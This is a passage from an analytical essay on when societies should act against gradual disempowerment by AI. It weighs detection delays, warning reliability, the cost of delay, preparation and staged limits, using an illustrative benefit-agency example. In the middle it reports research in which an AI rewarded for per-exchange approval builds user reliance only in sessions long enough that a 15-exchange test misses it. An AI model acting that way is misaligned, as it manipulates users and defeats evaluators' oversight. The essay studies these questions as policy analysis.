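Here γ is the average time between false alarms if nothing changes, and I is the information in each observation, meaning the average score it adds after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the rule by noting that the total score must reach ln(γ) before the alarm sounds to keep false alarms that rare, and that each observation adds I on average. If a normally distributed indicator shifts by μ standard deviations, I is μ²/2.

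If the office accepts one false alarm every 25 years (100 quarters), the evidence must reach about 4.6. A shift of half a standard deviation adds 0.125 a quarter, so this rule takes about 37 quarters, more than nine years, to flag it. A shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a quarter and takes about 9 quarters, so halving the effect makes detection take four times as long.

The rule overstates the delays when γ is only 100. A threshold of 4.6 guarantees an average of at least 100 quarters between false alarms, but the actual average is much longer, so the office could use a lower threshold. If it chose the threshold that gives an average of exactly 100 quarters, the delays would be about 15 and 6 quarters by standard approximations for CuSum. No other procedure has a shorter worst-case delay at the same false-alarm rate. A real office would probably take longer, because these figures assume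 that it knows the normal variation precisely, knows how large a shift to look for and gets independent data each quarter.

It could also accept more false alarms. If the office has a prior probability for the change, it can use a rule devised by Albert Shiryaev and sound the alarm once the updated probability passes a set level. In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, intervening is better than never acting when the probability that disempowerment is under way exceeds 11%. Even if up to 89% of alarms at that level were false, a society that expected no better evidence should still act on them, so the usual scientific standard of proof would be far too strict for this decision.

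### Why gradual drift is harder to detect

These delays apply to an indicator that jumps to a new level and stays there. A gradual loss of influence would more likely appear as a slow drift. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extends the rule to changes that grow or fade. The delay is then roughly the time until the accumulated information reaches ln(γ), and a slow drift provides very little information at the start.

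Suppose an indicator rises steadily by one standard deviation over ten years. With one false alarm per 100 quarters, the extended rule gives a detection delay of about 35 quarters, compared with 9 if the whole rise had come at once. The first five years provide less than a fifth of the evidence needed, because the information in each observation depends on the square of the shift. By the time the alarm sounds, almost nine-tenths of the rise has happened. A drift that continues eventually becomes obvious, but that helps little if the intervention needs to come early.

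Practical detection methods have the same difficulty. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) tested software that looks for changes in the logs of organizations' routine work, and found that it was more likely to miss gradual changes than sudden ones. A step becoming optional, as a caseworker's check might, was one of the kinds of gradual change it detected least well. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) reports that conventional methods detected the start of a gradual change only after a long delay, then marked it as complete too early.

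### How likely a warning must be

The running example has so far assumed that a society that waits will always learn the truth. Suppose instead that if disempowerment is under way, a warning appears with probability s. There are no false alarms, and intervening later still costs 10 and prevents 90% of the loss. The society intervenes only if it gets a warning.

If the threat is real and a warning appears, the society pays 10 and loses another 10. If no warning appears, it loses 100. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

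0.2 × [20s + 100(1 − s)] = 20 − 16s

| Detection probability (s) | Expected cost of waiting for a warning | Probability that the threat is real if no warning appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0% |
| 75% | 8 | 6% |
| 50% | 12 | 11% |
| 25% | 16 | 16% |
| 0% | 20 | 20% |

Acting now costs 12, so the advantage of waiting disappears when the detection probability falls to 0.5. At that point, if 100 societies faced this decision, 20 would be under threat and 10 of those would get a warning. Of the 90 that got no warning, 10 would still be under threat, or 11%, which is exactly the level at which intervening becomes worthwhile. Below 0.5, the threat remains likely enough without a warning that the society should intervene anyway. Since it would intervene with or without a warning, waiting for one has no option value.

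The more probable a society thinks the threat is, the higher the chance of detecting it must be to justify waiting. A society that puts the threat at 15% can wait even if a real threat would produce a warning only about 30% of the time, while one that puts it at 50% needs a detection probability of almost 90%.

False alarms make waiting less attractive because they sometimes lead the society to intervene unnecessarily. If a warning appears with probability f when there is no threat, the expected cost of waiting becomes 20 − 16s + 8f. The benefit agencies' drill correctly identified 15 of 20 dependent agencies and wrongly failed 20 of 80 sound ones, so s is 0.75 and f is 0.25. With an equally reliable test, the society's expected cost of waiting would be 10. Waiting would still be better than acting now, but by only 2, compared with 8 with perfect news.

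Only warnings that arrive before the decision count towards s. An indicator that takes 15 quarters (almost four years) on average to flag a change will often not have flagged it by a review after two years, however reliable it would be after ten.

### When no news isn't good news

Years without visible harm are reassuring only if harm would have become visible by then. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 20 years without a disaster lower the estimated probability that one is coming from 20% to about 8%. If the harm could not become visible during the first 15 years, only the last five would count as evidence, and the estimate should fall only to about 16%. That is still high enough to justify intervening in the running example.

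David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the short run will probably look very good for most people, as goods and services become cheaper and better. He thinks this phase could last a long time. Politicians who rely on AI advisers may even seem to represent voters better at first. If he is right, we should expect incomes and public satisfaction to rise in the early years whether or not people are losing influence, so neither could be used to tell whether they are.

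User ratings could be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief. But users who had acted against their own values, often with regret, gave lower ratings than average.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how a person's reliance on an AI could grow unnoticed. In its model, the person follows some share of the AI's advice, and the AI's messages can increase that share. If developers reward the AI for approval in each exchange, its best strategy may be to build reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the AI builds reliance in sessions of 16 exchanges but never in sessions of 15, so a test with 15 exchanges would not detect the problem. Checking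 individual messages doesn't solve this, because a message can increase reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway.

Official records may also depend on the systems being assessed. If the benefit software writes the case summaries, auditors who read them see each claim as the software presented it. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to judge conversations with Claude. They checked its ratings against human ones and found that over 95% were within one level of severity, but a government would want assessors who don't work for the developer. Formal political indicators can also miss disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* imagines a future where representatives simply ratify what algorithms recommend. An index that counted elections and parliamentary votes would show no decline in that future.

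Shifting baselines can hide a loss even when the data are accurate. If the statistics office compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, the indicator that rises by one standard deviation over ten years will appear to have risen by only a tenth of one each time, a shift that Xie and colleagues describe as invisible to the eye. The agency could make a similar mistake by comparing its software with unaided caseworkers. As the caseworkers lose practice, the software looks better every year, although the agency is becoming more dependent on it. Oberman instead measures losses against the person's original abilities, while acknowledging that unaided skill decays with disuse.

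An absence of warning signs can also mean that nobody was looking for them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that halted about 10% of the early internet in less than a day in 1988. No agency was monitoring for such an event because nobody had thought it plausible. This was a failure to detect a problem rather than a failure to act on a warning.

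### Harms that leave many traces

A good reply to this pessimism is that if AI weakened human influence throughout the economy and the state, the effects should appear in many places, such as hiring, wages, training, tax revenue, appeals against official decisions and the results of drills. An office that combined these indicators could notice a change too small to stand out in any one of them.

The detection rule supports this, because information from independent indicators adds up. Four indicators that each shift by half a standard deviation are as informative as one that shifts by a full standard deviation. By the first-order rule, using four such indicators instead of one cuts the delay from 37 quarters to about 9, and using 16 cuts it to just over 2. The office would need to pool the evidence before deciding whether to raise an alarm. If it watched 100 indicators separately and each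 gave a false alarm once per 100 quarters, it would get about one false alarm every quarter.

But indicators are rarely independent. A recession, for example, affects hiring, wages and tax revenue together. If half of the variation in every indicator came from such a common source, even an unlimited number of indicators would only double the information from one, and the rule's delay could not fall below about 18 quarters. Halme and Koivunen also note that a change is harder to detect when nobody knows in advance which indicators it will affect.

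Large samples also help by reducing random noise. Sharma and colleagues saw a trend within about a year but couldn't determine its cause. With many traces, researchers may therefore detect a change quickly without being able to tell whether people have lost influence.

The reply would be strongest if it rested on indicators of whether people can still take decisions back from AI. These include how many planted mistakes overseers catch, how long an agency needs to restore human processing, how many people are training for the work and whether a change of government still changes what automated agencies do. People who don't depend on the software would have to collect the data and compare them with a fixed baseline from before the agencies adopted it. If these indicators held steady for years while the use of AI grew, that would be real evidence against disempowerment.

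The weight of that evidence would depend on the detection probability, which governments can partly test. They could run the drill in agencies already known to have lost the staff needed to decide claims themselves. If the drill identified fewer than half of these agencies, a pass elsewhere would be too weak as evidence to justify holding back, based on the figures in the example.

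## How delay changes the cost of intervening

Even a reliable warning helps less if the measure has become more expensive by the time the warning arrives. In the example so far, the cost of intervening later has stayed at 10. At the benefit agency, limiting delegation costs little more than wages while the caseworkers are still there. Once they have left, the agency also has to recruit and train their successors, and run both systems side by side until the new staff can handle the work.

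### Whether to wait another year

A society that can reconsider every year should delay an intervention another year only if the expected value of what it would learn exceeds the losses from delay. Those losses include any increase in the intervention's cost, any reduction in its effectiveness, and the harm suffered in the meantime.

In the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a study will settle whether disempowerment is under way. There is an 80% probability that the threat isn't real, in which case the study would save the society an unnecessary payment of 10. The expected benefit of waiting a year is therefore 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8.

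Suppose also that the price of intervening rises by 3% a year. The society pays this increase unless good news arrives, so the increase adds an expected 0.28. The share of the loss that the measure prevents falls by two percentage points a year, one point because some harm has already happened and one because the measure works less well against the rest. This adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The total of 0.68 is less than 0.8, so the society should wait. If the price rose by 5% a year, the total would be 0.86, and the society should act now.

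In general, another year of waiting is worthwhile if

n(1 − p)K > [1 − n(1 − p)]ΔK + pDΔe

Here n is the chance that the news arrives within the year, ΔK is the rise in price, and Δe is the fall in the share of the loss that the measure prevents. With the original 3% price rise, a society that puts the probability of the threat at 50% should act now, because the left side is 0.5 and the right side is about 1.3.

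The rule covers only the year ahead, so it can give the wrong answer when the news will come all at once. If a three-year trial reports only at the end, a society following the rule would stop waiting immediately, because the first two years bring no news. But if the trial is certain to settle the question, waiting for it has an expected cost of about 5.4, compared with 12 for acting now. A government should therefore check when news is due as well as how much it expects in the next twelve months.

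The opposite danger is repeated postponement. Bostrom notes that people often care much more about immediate downsides than distant ones, like a swimmer who has decided to swim but balks at the cold water. He is writing about the launch of superintelligence, but a legislature could put off limiting AI in the same way, deciding each year that next year would be better.

### Prices that rise, jump or fall

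Suppose delay multiplies the cost of intervening by g. If the news is perfect and the later intervention still prevents 90% of the loss, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × (10g + 10), or 2g + 2. This equals the expected cost of acting now, 12, when g is 5, so acting now is better only if delay raises the cost of intervening more than fivefold.

The break-even multiple is 1/p, where p is the probability a society assigns to the threat, because a society that waits bears the higher cost only if the threat is real. At a probability of 50%, it can therefore tolerate only a doubling of the cost. The multiple is lower if delay also makes the measure less effective. If a later intervention would prevent only 70% of the loss, a society that puts the threat at 20% breaks even when the cost triples.

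If the cost of intervening rises smoothly, society has a long time to act unless the rise is steep. At 3% a year, the cost takes 54 years to rise fivefold, but at 20% a year it takes less than nine.

The cost of some interventions would stay flat and then jump. For example, restoring human decisions at the benefit agency might become much more expensive when its last experienced trainer retires. If the ministry knows the retirement date, it can safely wait until shortly before, but otherwise it risks a jump in every year of delay. Suppose a jump would make the intervention too expensive to be worthwhile, leaving an expected loss of 20, and that the intervention's cost and effect otherwise stay the same. With a 10% chance of decisive news each year, the society should wait another year only if the yearly chance of a jump is below about 9%.

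Prices can also fall, for instance if better software makes it cheaper to audit automated decisions. In the example, if prices fell by 3% a year, waiting for the first year would save the society about 0.3 but lose it 0.4 because the measure would become less effective. The society should therefore still act now if it has no prospect of learning anything new.

### Several moderate problems at once

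Waiting can be the worse choice even if none of its drawbacks is severe. Suppose that delay doubles the cost of intervening (g = 2) and reduces the share of the loss it prevents to 70% (e2 = 0.7). Suppose also that a warning appears in 80% of cases if the threat is real (s = 0.8) and in 10% of cases if it isn't (f = 0.1).

If the threat is real and a warning appears, the society spends 20 on intervening and still loses 30. If no warning appears, it loses 100. A real threat therefore costs 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 on average. Because the threat has a 20% probability of being real, this adds 0.2 × 60 = 12 to the expected cost of waiting. Interventions after false alarms add 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.6. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 13.6, compared with 12 for acting now.

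| Problem | Expected cost of waiting with only this problem | Expected cost of waiting with the other three problems |
|---|---|---|
| The price doubles | 6 | 11.2 |
| The later intervention prevents only 70% of the loss | 8 | 10.4 |
| Only 80% of real threats produce a warning | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| 10% of unreal threats produce a false alarm | 4.8 | 12 |

None of the four problems alone comes close to reversing the case for waiting, but together they do. Someone who favours delay could therefore be right that each objection is insufficient by itself and still recommend the wrong policy. But solving any one of the problems would make waiting at least as good as acting now. A government that wants to wait could, for example, find a way to keep the price from doubling.

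Together, the four problems add 9.6 to the cost of waiting, slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, which is 10. They overlap because a society that never gets a warning doesn't pay the higher price or use the weaker measure.

### Estimates from climate policy

Economists have studied the cost of delay most thoroughly for climate change. *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change* (2014), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, reviews 16 studies containing 106 pairs of simulations. Both simulations in a pair reach the same climate target, but action starts later in one. On average, each decade of delay raises the cost of reaching the target by about 40%.

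Because the target stays the same, this figure corresponds to g in the example. A government could instead make the same effort later and miss the target, which corresponds to a lower e2. Using one leading model, the Council estimates that warming of 3°C instead of 2°C would cost an extra 0.9% of world output each year.

The cost of delay varies widely around the average. In one study that the Council reviews, starting in 2020 instead of 2010 raised the cost of meeting a strict target by between 50% and 700%, depending on the model, and starting in 2030 made the target unreachable. Delay costs much less when the target is looser. In another set of simulations, a 20-year delay added a median of $4.7 trillion to the cost of limiting greenhouse gases to 550 parts per million, but only $0.7 trillion for a limit of 650.

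The 40% may be too low, since it leaves out simulations in which delay made the target impossible, and the main analysis also excludes cost increases of 400% or more. On the other hand, the Council was arguing for the government's own climate policy, including a proposed rule on power plants. In more recent modelling by Energy Innovation, an American climate policy group, starting in 2030 instead of 2021 adds nearly three-quarters to the total cost of bringing US emissions to net zero by 2050, and leaves companies with more plants and equipment to abandon early.

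Even these increases wouldn't justify acting now in the running example if nothing else changed. The price would take about 48 years to rise fivefold at 40% a decade, and about 26 years at Energy Innovation's rate. The climate simulations also assume a fixed target, so they exclude the possibility that society learns something that changes it. They therefore estimate the cost of delay, but not the value of news to weigh against it.

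The price of a measure can also be a poor guide to the harm done by delaying it. *The welfare cost of delayed climate policy* explains that greater climate damage pushes carbon prices up, while innovation in clean technology pushes them down. The study therefore estimates the loss of welfare directly, and finds that a delay of just five or ten years causes enormous losses. Similarly, the price of a limit on AI might stay the same for years because auditing became cheaper while lost staff became harder to replace.

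The cheapest plan usually starts with a low carbon price and raises it over time. In most models, starting gently now costs less than starting later and cutting emissions quickly. Falling technology costs are a common argument for delay, but most of the simulations that the Council reviews include them. The Council adds that clean technology gets cheaper partly because policy gives companies a reason to invest in it. Tools for checking automated decisions may likewise improve slowly if nobody has to use them.

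### How quickly the price could rise for AI

No comparable body of estimates exists for limits on AI. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, but a government can introduce new software in many offices within a year. If the number of decisions delegated to AI doubled every two years, and the cost of taking them back rose in proportion, that cost would triple in just over three years and rise fivefold in less than five.

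But the cost of intervening needn't follow adoption so closely. A ministry that gives a drafting tool to 10,000 officials can remove it within weeks if they can still write letters without it. An agency that dismisses 30 specialists may need years to replace them, even though the change hardly shows in national figures. Estimates of how many tasks AI could take over, such as the one in *The Delegation Divide*, are even less informative about g than adoption figures.

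It would be more useful to ask agencies each year what it would cost them to restore human decision-making within, say, six months. The ministry could check a few of the answers with drills. If the cost rose by 3% a year, the ministry would have little reason to hurry on that account. If it doubled between two surveys, the argument that the government can always act later would be much weaker.

### Work that is better done later

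Some work on a risk is more valuable when done later. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord attributed this to "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing what form a distant threat will take and how best to reduce it. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

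The same applies to detailed rules for AI. A law written for software that drafts letters may be of little use once AI agents handle whole cases. A later law could cover the systems that agencies use by then, so it might have more effect than an early one.

Ord also identified work that is better done early. Correcting a mistaken strategy helps more the sooner it happens. People who acquire skills or political influence early have longer to use them, and those who recruit others can multiply the effort available later. He thought such work could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early. Some research also requires a long series of steps that more staff can't speed up, but he was less certain how early it needs to start. Broadly, he recommended building general capacity first and leaving most specialized work until later.

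*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do some specialized work early. Nobody knows when a risk will arrive, and if it arrives soon, few people will have had time to work on it. An extra year of work would then make a larger difference than if thousands of others had contributed over several decades.

He compared work that would help if human-level AI arrived within 20 years with work that would help if it took 20 to 70 years. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then inversely proportional to the total effort.

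Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. According to their median estimates, early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But work done at the time would be 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival, and the early problem would receive a tenth as much total effort as the late one. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as one on the late problem.

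In a second model, work done now attracts more work in the future, so the comparison depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. This gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The estimates varied so widely that the ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.1, combining the lowest estimates, to about 150, combining the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the two kinds of work had broadly similar value, and that early arrival might deserve more attention than it was getting.

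In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord similarly argues that governments can't wait until it's clear when AI will transform the world. His median date is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He argues that the timing probably won't be clear until the changes are already under way, when governments would have only blunt and ineffective measures left. He recommends that they hedge more against early arrival but warns against plans tailored to today's companies and politicians, since the world could look very different by 2035.

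His advice to plan for the whole range also applies to the price of a later intervention. Suppose the price will rise either by half, in which case waiting for perfect news costs 5, or so far that intervening is no longer worthwhile, in which case waiting costs 20. The society should act now if the chance of the larger rise is above 47%. At 48%, the smaller rise is still more likely, so a government that planned only for the most likely outcome would wrongly wait.

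### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom proposes instead that society move quickly towards advanced AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He favours moving quickly because people die while they wait. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would let medicine hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then increase average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

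Society can also wait while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk is P today and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[P(m₀ + ρ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the current yearly death rate of 1/40, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400, and ρ is the rate at which people discount future years of life. If the formula gives a negative number, society should launch at once. The table shows the formula's results for a starting risk of 50%.

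| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay without discounting | Risk at launch without discounting | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 15 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |

Without discounting, long delays make sense only when safety progress is moderately fast. Very slow progress isn't worth waiting for, and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Discounting makes people more careful in this version because it reduces the value of the centuries they hope to gain. But if life after the launch would be much better than life today, discounting can make them less careful because they become impatient for the improvement.

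Bostrom's fuller model distinguishes the time before advanced AI exists from the time between its development and deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow. For many of the risk levels and rates of progress he considers, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. It can be worth developing the system sooner so that this research can start.

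In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. Bostrom stresses that such tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

He also describes how a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more. A badly designed rule could add bureaucracy without reducing the danger, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden leap in AI capabilities once it ended. In the running example, these problems would make acting now less effective or raise its cost above 10.

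The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that his choice of what to count largely determines the answer. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, measured in quality-adjusted years of life, though many of those people also want humanity to survive them. His simple model treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half the population. Most people would reject the second as monstrous, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it might leave nobody alive. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to other work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

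The result depends just as much on the prospect of living for 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 33%. Medicine might also make great progress without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that people would then lose less by waiting, but he treats this as a variation on his model rather than a main alternative.

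For gradual disempowerment, it matters more that his model has only two outcomes, a successful launch and a catastrophe that kills everyone. It leaves out the possibility that people live long, healthy lives but have no say in how society is run. Even if having no say made each year half as good as a year today, a 94% risk of extinction would be worth taking under his formula to reach that future, because the additional centuries of life outweigh everything else. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would have to add it to the model separately.

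### Harm without a launch date

Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through many gradual steps instead of a single launch, but he expects his main points to apply anyway. The case for a late pause doesn't apply well to gradual disempowerment, though. In his model, the danger from AI comes from the launch, so society can pause just before it, but there is no such moment if people lose influence through everyday use of AI.

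The burst of learning he expects once the system exists would also be less useful, since lost skills show only after years of use. If the government paused further deployment after agencies had begun to delegate, caseworkers in those agencies would keep losing skills unless they had claims to decide.

When harm accumulates, the damage done before a late intervention starts may matter more than the intervention's price. Suppose the loss of 100 builds up evenly over 20 years, and an intervention prevents 90% of whatever hasn't happened yet. Intervening after five years then prevents 67.5% of the total loss, and intervening after ten prevents 45%. If the price doesn't change, waiting for perfect news is better than acting now as long as the news arrives within about nine years. After that, intervening would prevent less than the break-even share of 50%. If the price rises by 40% a decade, the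 average for climate policy, the limit falls only to about eight years.

Imperfect warnings shorten the worthwhile wait much more. If 80% of real threats produce a warning and 10% of unreal ones produce a false alarm, the longest worthwhile wait for the society is between five and six years, even if the cost of intervening stays constant.

If a loss starts slowly and then accelerates, there is more time to wait for evidence. For example, if the accumulated harm grows with the square of time, waiting could still be better than acting early even if perfect information took 13 years to arrive. However, a slow start also makes the harm harder to detect, so the information would probably take longer to arrive.

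One advantage of having no launch date is that governments can apply the yearly rule to each use of AI separately. For easily reversed uses, such as drafting letters, even a small chance of useful news justifies waiting. For software that decides benefit claims, the same chance may not be enough, because each caseworker who retires and isn't replaced makes a later limit more expensive and less effective.

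## Preparing to act, acting in stages and building in repeal

In the running example, acting now costs 12, while waiting has an expected cost of 13.6 if delay makes the intervention more expensive and less effective and the warnings are imperfect. But a society has options between full intervention and doing nothing. It can fund better warnings and a faster response while postponing the intervention. It can also let AI spread only as fast as society learns about the risks, or adopt a limit that expires if no threat appears.

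### What preparation is worth

Suppose the society spends 1 now on monitoring and legal readiness. For the benefit agencies, this might pay for yearly drills, a register of former caseworkers willing to return, and a draft law that parliament could pass within weeks. Suppose also, for illustration, that this spending raises the chance that a real threat produces a warning from 80% to 95%, and cuts the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 5%. A later intervention then costs 1.2 times as much as an early one instead of twice as much, and prevents 80% of the loss instead of 70%.

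If the threat is real and a warning appears, the intervention costs 12 and the society still loses 20. If no warning appears, it loses 100. The average cost of a real threat is therefore 0.95 × 32 + 0.05 × 100 = 35.4, which adds 0.2 × 35.4 = 7.08 to the expected cost. False alarms add 0.8 × 0.05 × 12 = 0.48, and preparation adds 1. The total is 8.56, which is 3.44 less than the cost of acting now. Preparation would therefore be worthwhile at any cost below 4.44.

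Monitoring and legal readiness are worth more together than separately. Leaving out what the society would pay for them, better monitoring alone would lower the cost of waiting to 11.3, and legal readiness alone would lower it to 10.1. Compared with acting now, they would save only 0.7 and 1.9, because waiting without either costs 1.6 more than acting now, and each measure alone must first make up that difference.

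The next table shows how the comparison changes with the society's belief about the threat.

| Probability that the threat is real | Never act | Act now | Wait unprepared | Prepare, then wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 5 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| 35% | 35 | 13.5 | 22.3 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 | 31 | 19 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss if the probability of disempowerment is between about 2.5% and 34%. People with widely different estimates could therefore agree on preparing, though not those who put the probability at 50% or higher.

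The result depends heavily on how well preparation works. If the society got only half of each improvement for the same money, the total would be 11.6, barely better than acting now. The calculation also assumes that a prepared government will intervene once warned, which is far from certain.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* gives a similar rule for firms: a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. High uncertainty isn't enough to justify a pilot, and advice to "start small" is incomplete unless the firm learns something it can use at full scale. The analogy is loose, since the firm is learning to adopt AI and the government would be learning to limit it, but the same test applies. An advisory committee on AI is cheap, but the money is wasted if the committee leaves behind no trained staff, data or draft law, because it then improves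 neither the warnings nor the response.

### Radical optionality

The fullest case for preparation comes from two legal researchers, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. Their argument has four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
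- Nobody knows with any confidence what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society can't wait until the technology exists.

A preview page for the essay by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. The published essay doesn't include it among its premises, which makes the argument stronger, because someone who expects more harm than good has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator. The argument depends most on the last of the four premises, because a government that could recruit and train its experts in a month could safely wait for the evidence before doing so.

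Many of the measures would gather information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish facts about their models, from reporting requirements, which make them give more sensitive facts to a government office. Auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. The law would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a rule. Governments would also test advanced models, share the results with allies, help developers protect their systems from theft, and hire more experts than they currently need. One proposal is a reserve corps of industry specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency.

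Preparatory measures can take very little work. According to Winter and Bullock, a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. A government can drop preparatory measures as easily as it can drop limits, and perhaps more easily, since few voters will notice.

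Winter and Bullock also want rules that regulators can update. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for one of the best reasoning systems of the time. The governor had already vetoed the bill, but if it had become law, changing its threshold would have required new legislation, whereas an agency could have revised its own definition much faster. Winter and Bullock also oppose laws that stop American states from regulating AI before any federal rule exists, because such laws are hard to reverse and so remove options. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

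They argue that governments should be ready to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these measures. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, they write, a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would justify it many times over. In the running example, preparation is worth at most 4.44, or about 4% of the possible loss. If the loss is a large part of what a society values, 4% of it is far more than any plausible budget for auditors. The argument is weaker for political capital, because a government has only so much, and what it uses on a reporting law may not be available later for the limit itself.

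The essay is mostly about a few developers of advanced models, so its measures would need adapting to gradual disempowerment. Safety reports from five companies won't show whether a benefit agency can still decide a claim without AI. An equivalent duty would require agencies to report how many decisions they delegate to AI, how many of their staff can still do the work, and what it would cost to take the decisions back. The law could protect a caseworker who reveals that nobody reads the AI's drafts any more. The reserve corps could consist of retired caseworkers.

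### Too little action, or too much power

People who want restrictions now object that preparation allows the damage to continue. Winter and Bullock reply that governments have been bad at predicting technology. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 American law on home taping mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They also think that stronger measures, such as a treaty against developing advanced AI, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that people who want them should support preparation in the meantime. Bullock accepts that the strategy doesn't go far enough from their point of view, but thinks it would still be better than the status quo.

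That reply works as an argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show that preparation is enough. In the running example, preparation isn't enough for anyone who puts the probability of the threat above about 34%. A legislature might also pass a reporting law and consider the matter settled. But a government can prepare in some areas and act in others. It might only monitor the drafting of letters, while requiring human decisions in courts and elections from the start.

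The opposite objection is that governments will use whatever powers they have. Winter and Bullock accept as legitimate the concern that giving regulators hammers might lead them to "hallucinate nails". They answer that elected politicians must supervise the agencies, and that most of their own proposals add knowledge rather than power.

In the example, a prepared society does better than one that acts now as long as it intervenes needlessly in fewer than about 41% of the cases in which there is no threat. That margin is generous, but it allows only for honest mistakes. A government might also use its new powers to punish opponents or entrench itself, which would also reduce the public's influence.

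Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute in which, they say, the US government appeared to be abusing wartime powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. But a government might need those same powers in a real emergency. They suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

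Supervision is also hard to guarantee. In reply to Bullock, one reader said the US Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission, which has handled much of American technology regulation, is no longer independent of the president. The reader thought this made it very difficult to build an expert staff that outlasts one administration. If so, preparation may be worth less in the United States than Winter and Bullock suppose, and a country with a more stable civil service would get more for the same money.

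### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A society can also act in stages by capping how far a technology may spread in each period. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. In their model, the regulator sets each period's cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows so far and that the scale can't be reduced later. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and chooses its own scale. The regulator can learn both from use and from the passage of time. It raises the next cap after good news and may leave it unchanged after bad news.

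In Gans's simplified example, deployment is irreversible and society learns from use. The best cap allows half of all possible uses in the first period, then the rest if no warning has appeared. A firm that bears only half of the damage would prefer to deploy everything at once, which would reduce the public's expected gain from about 0.17 to zero.

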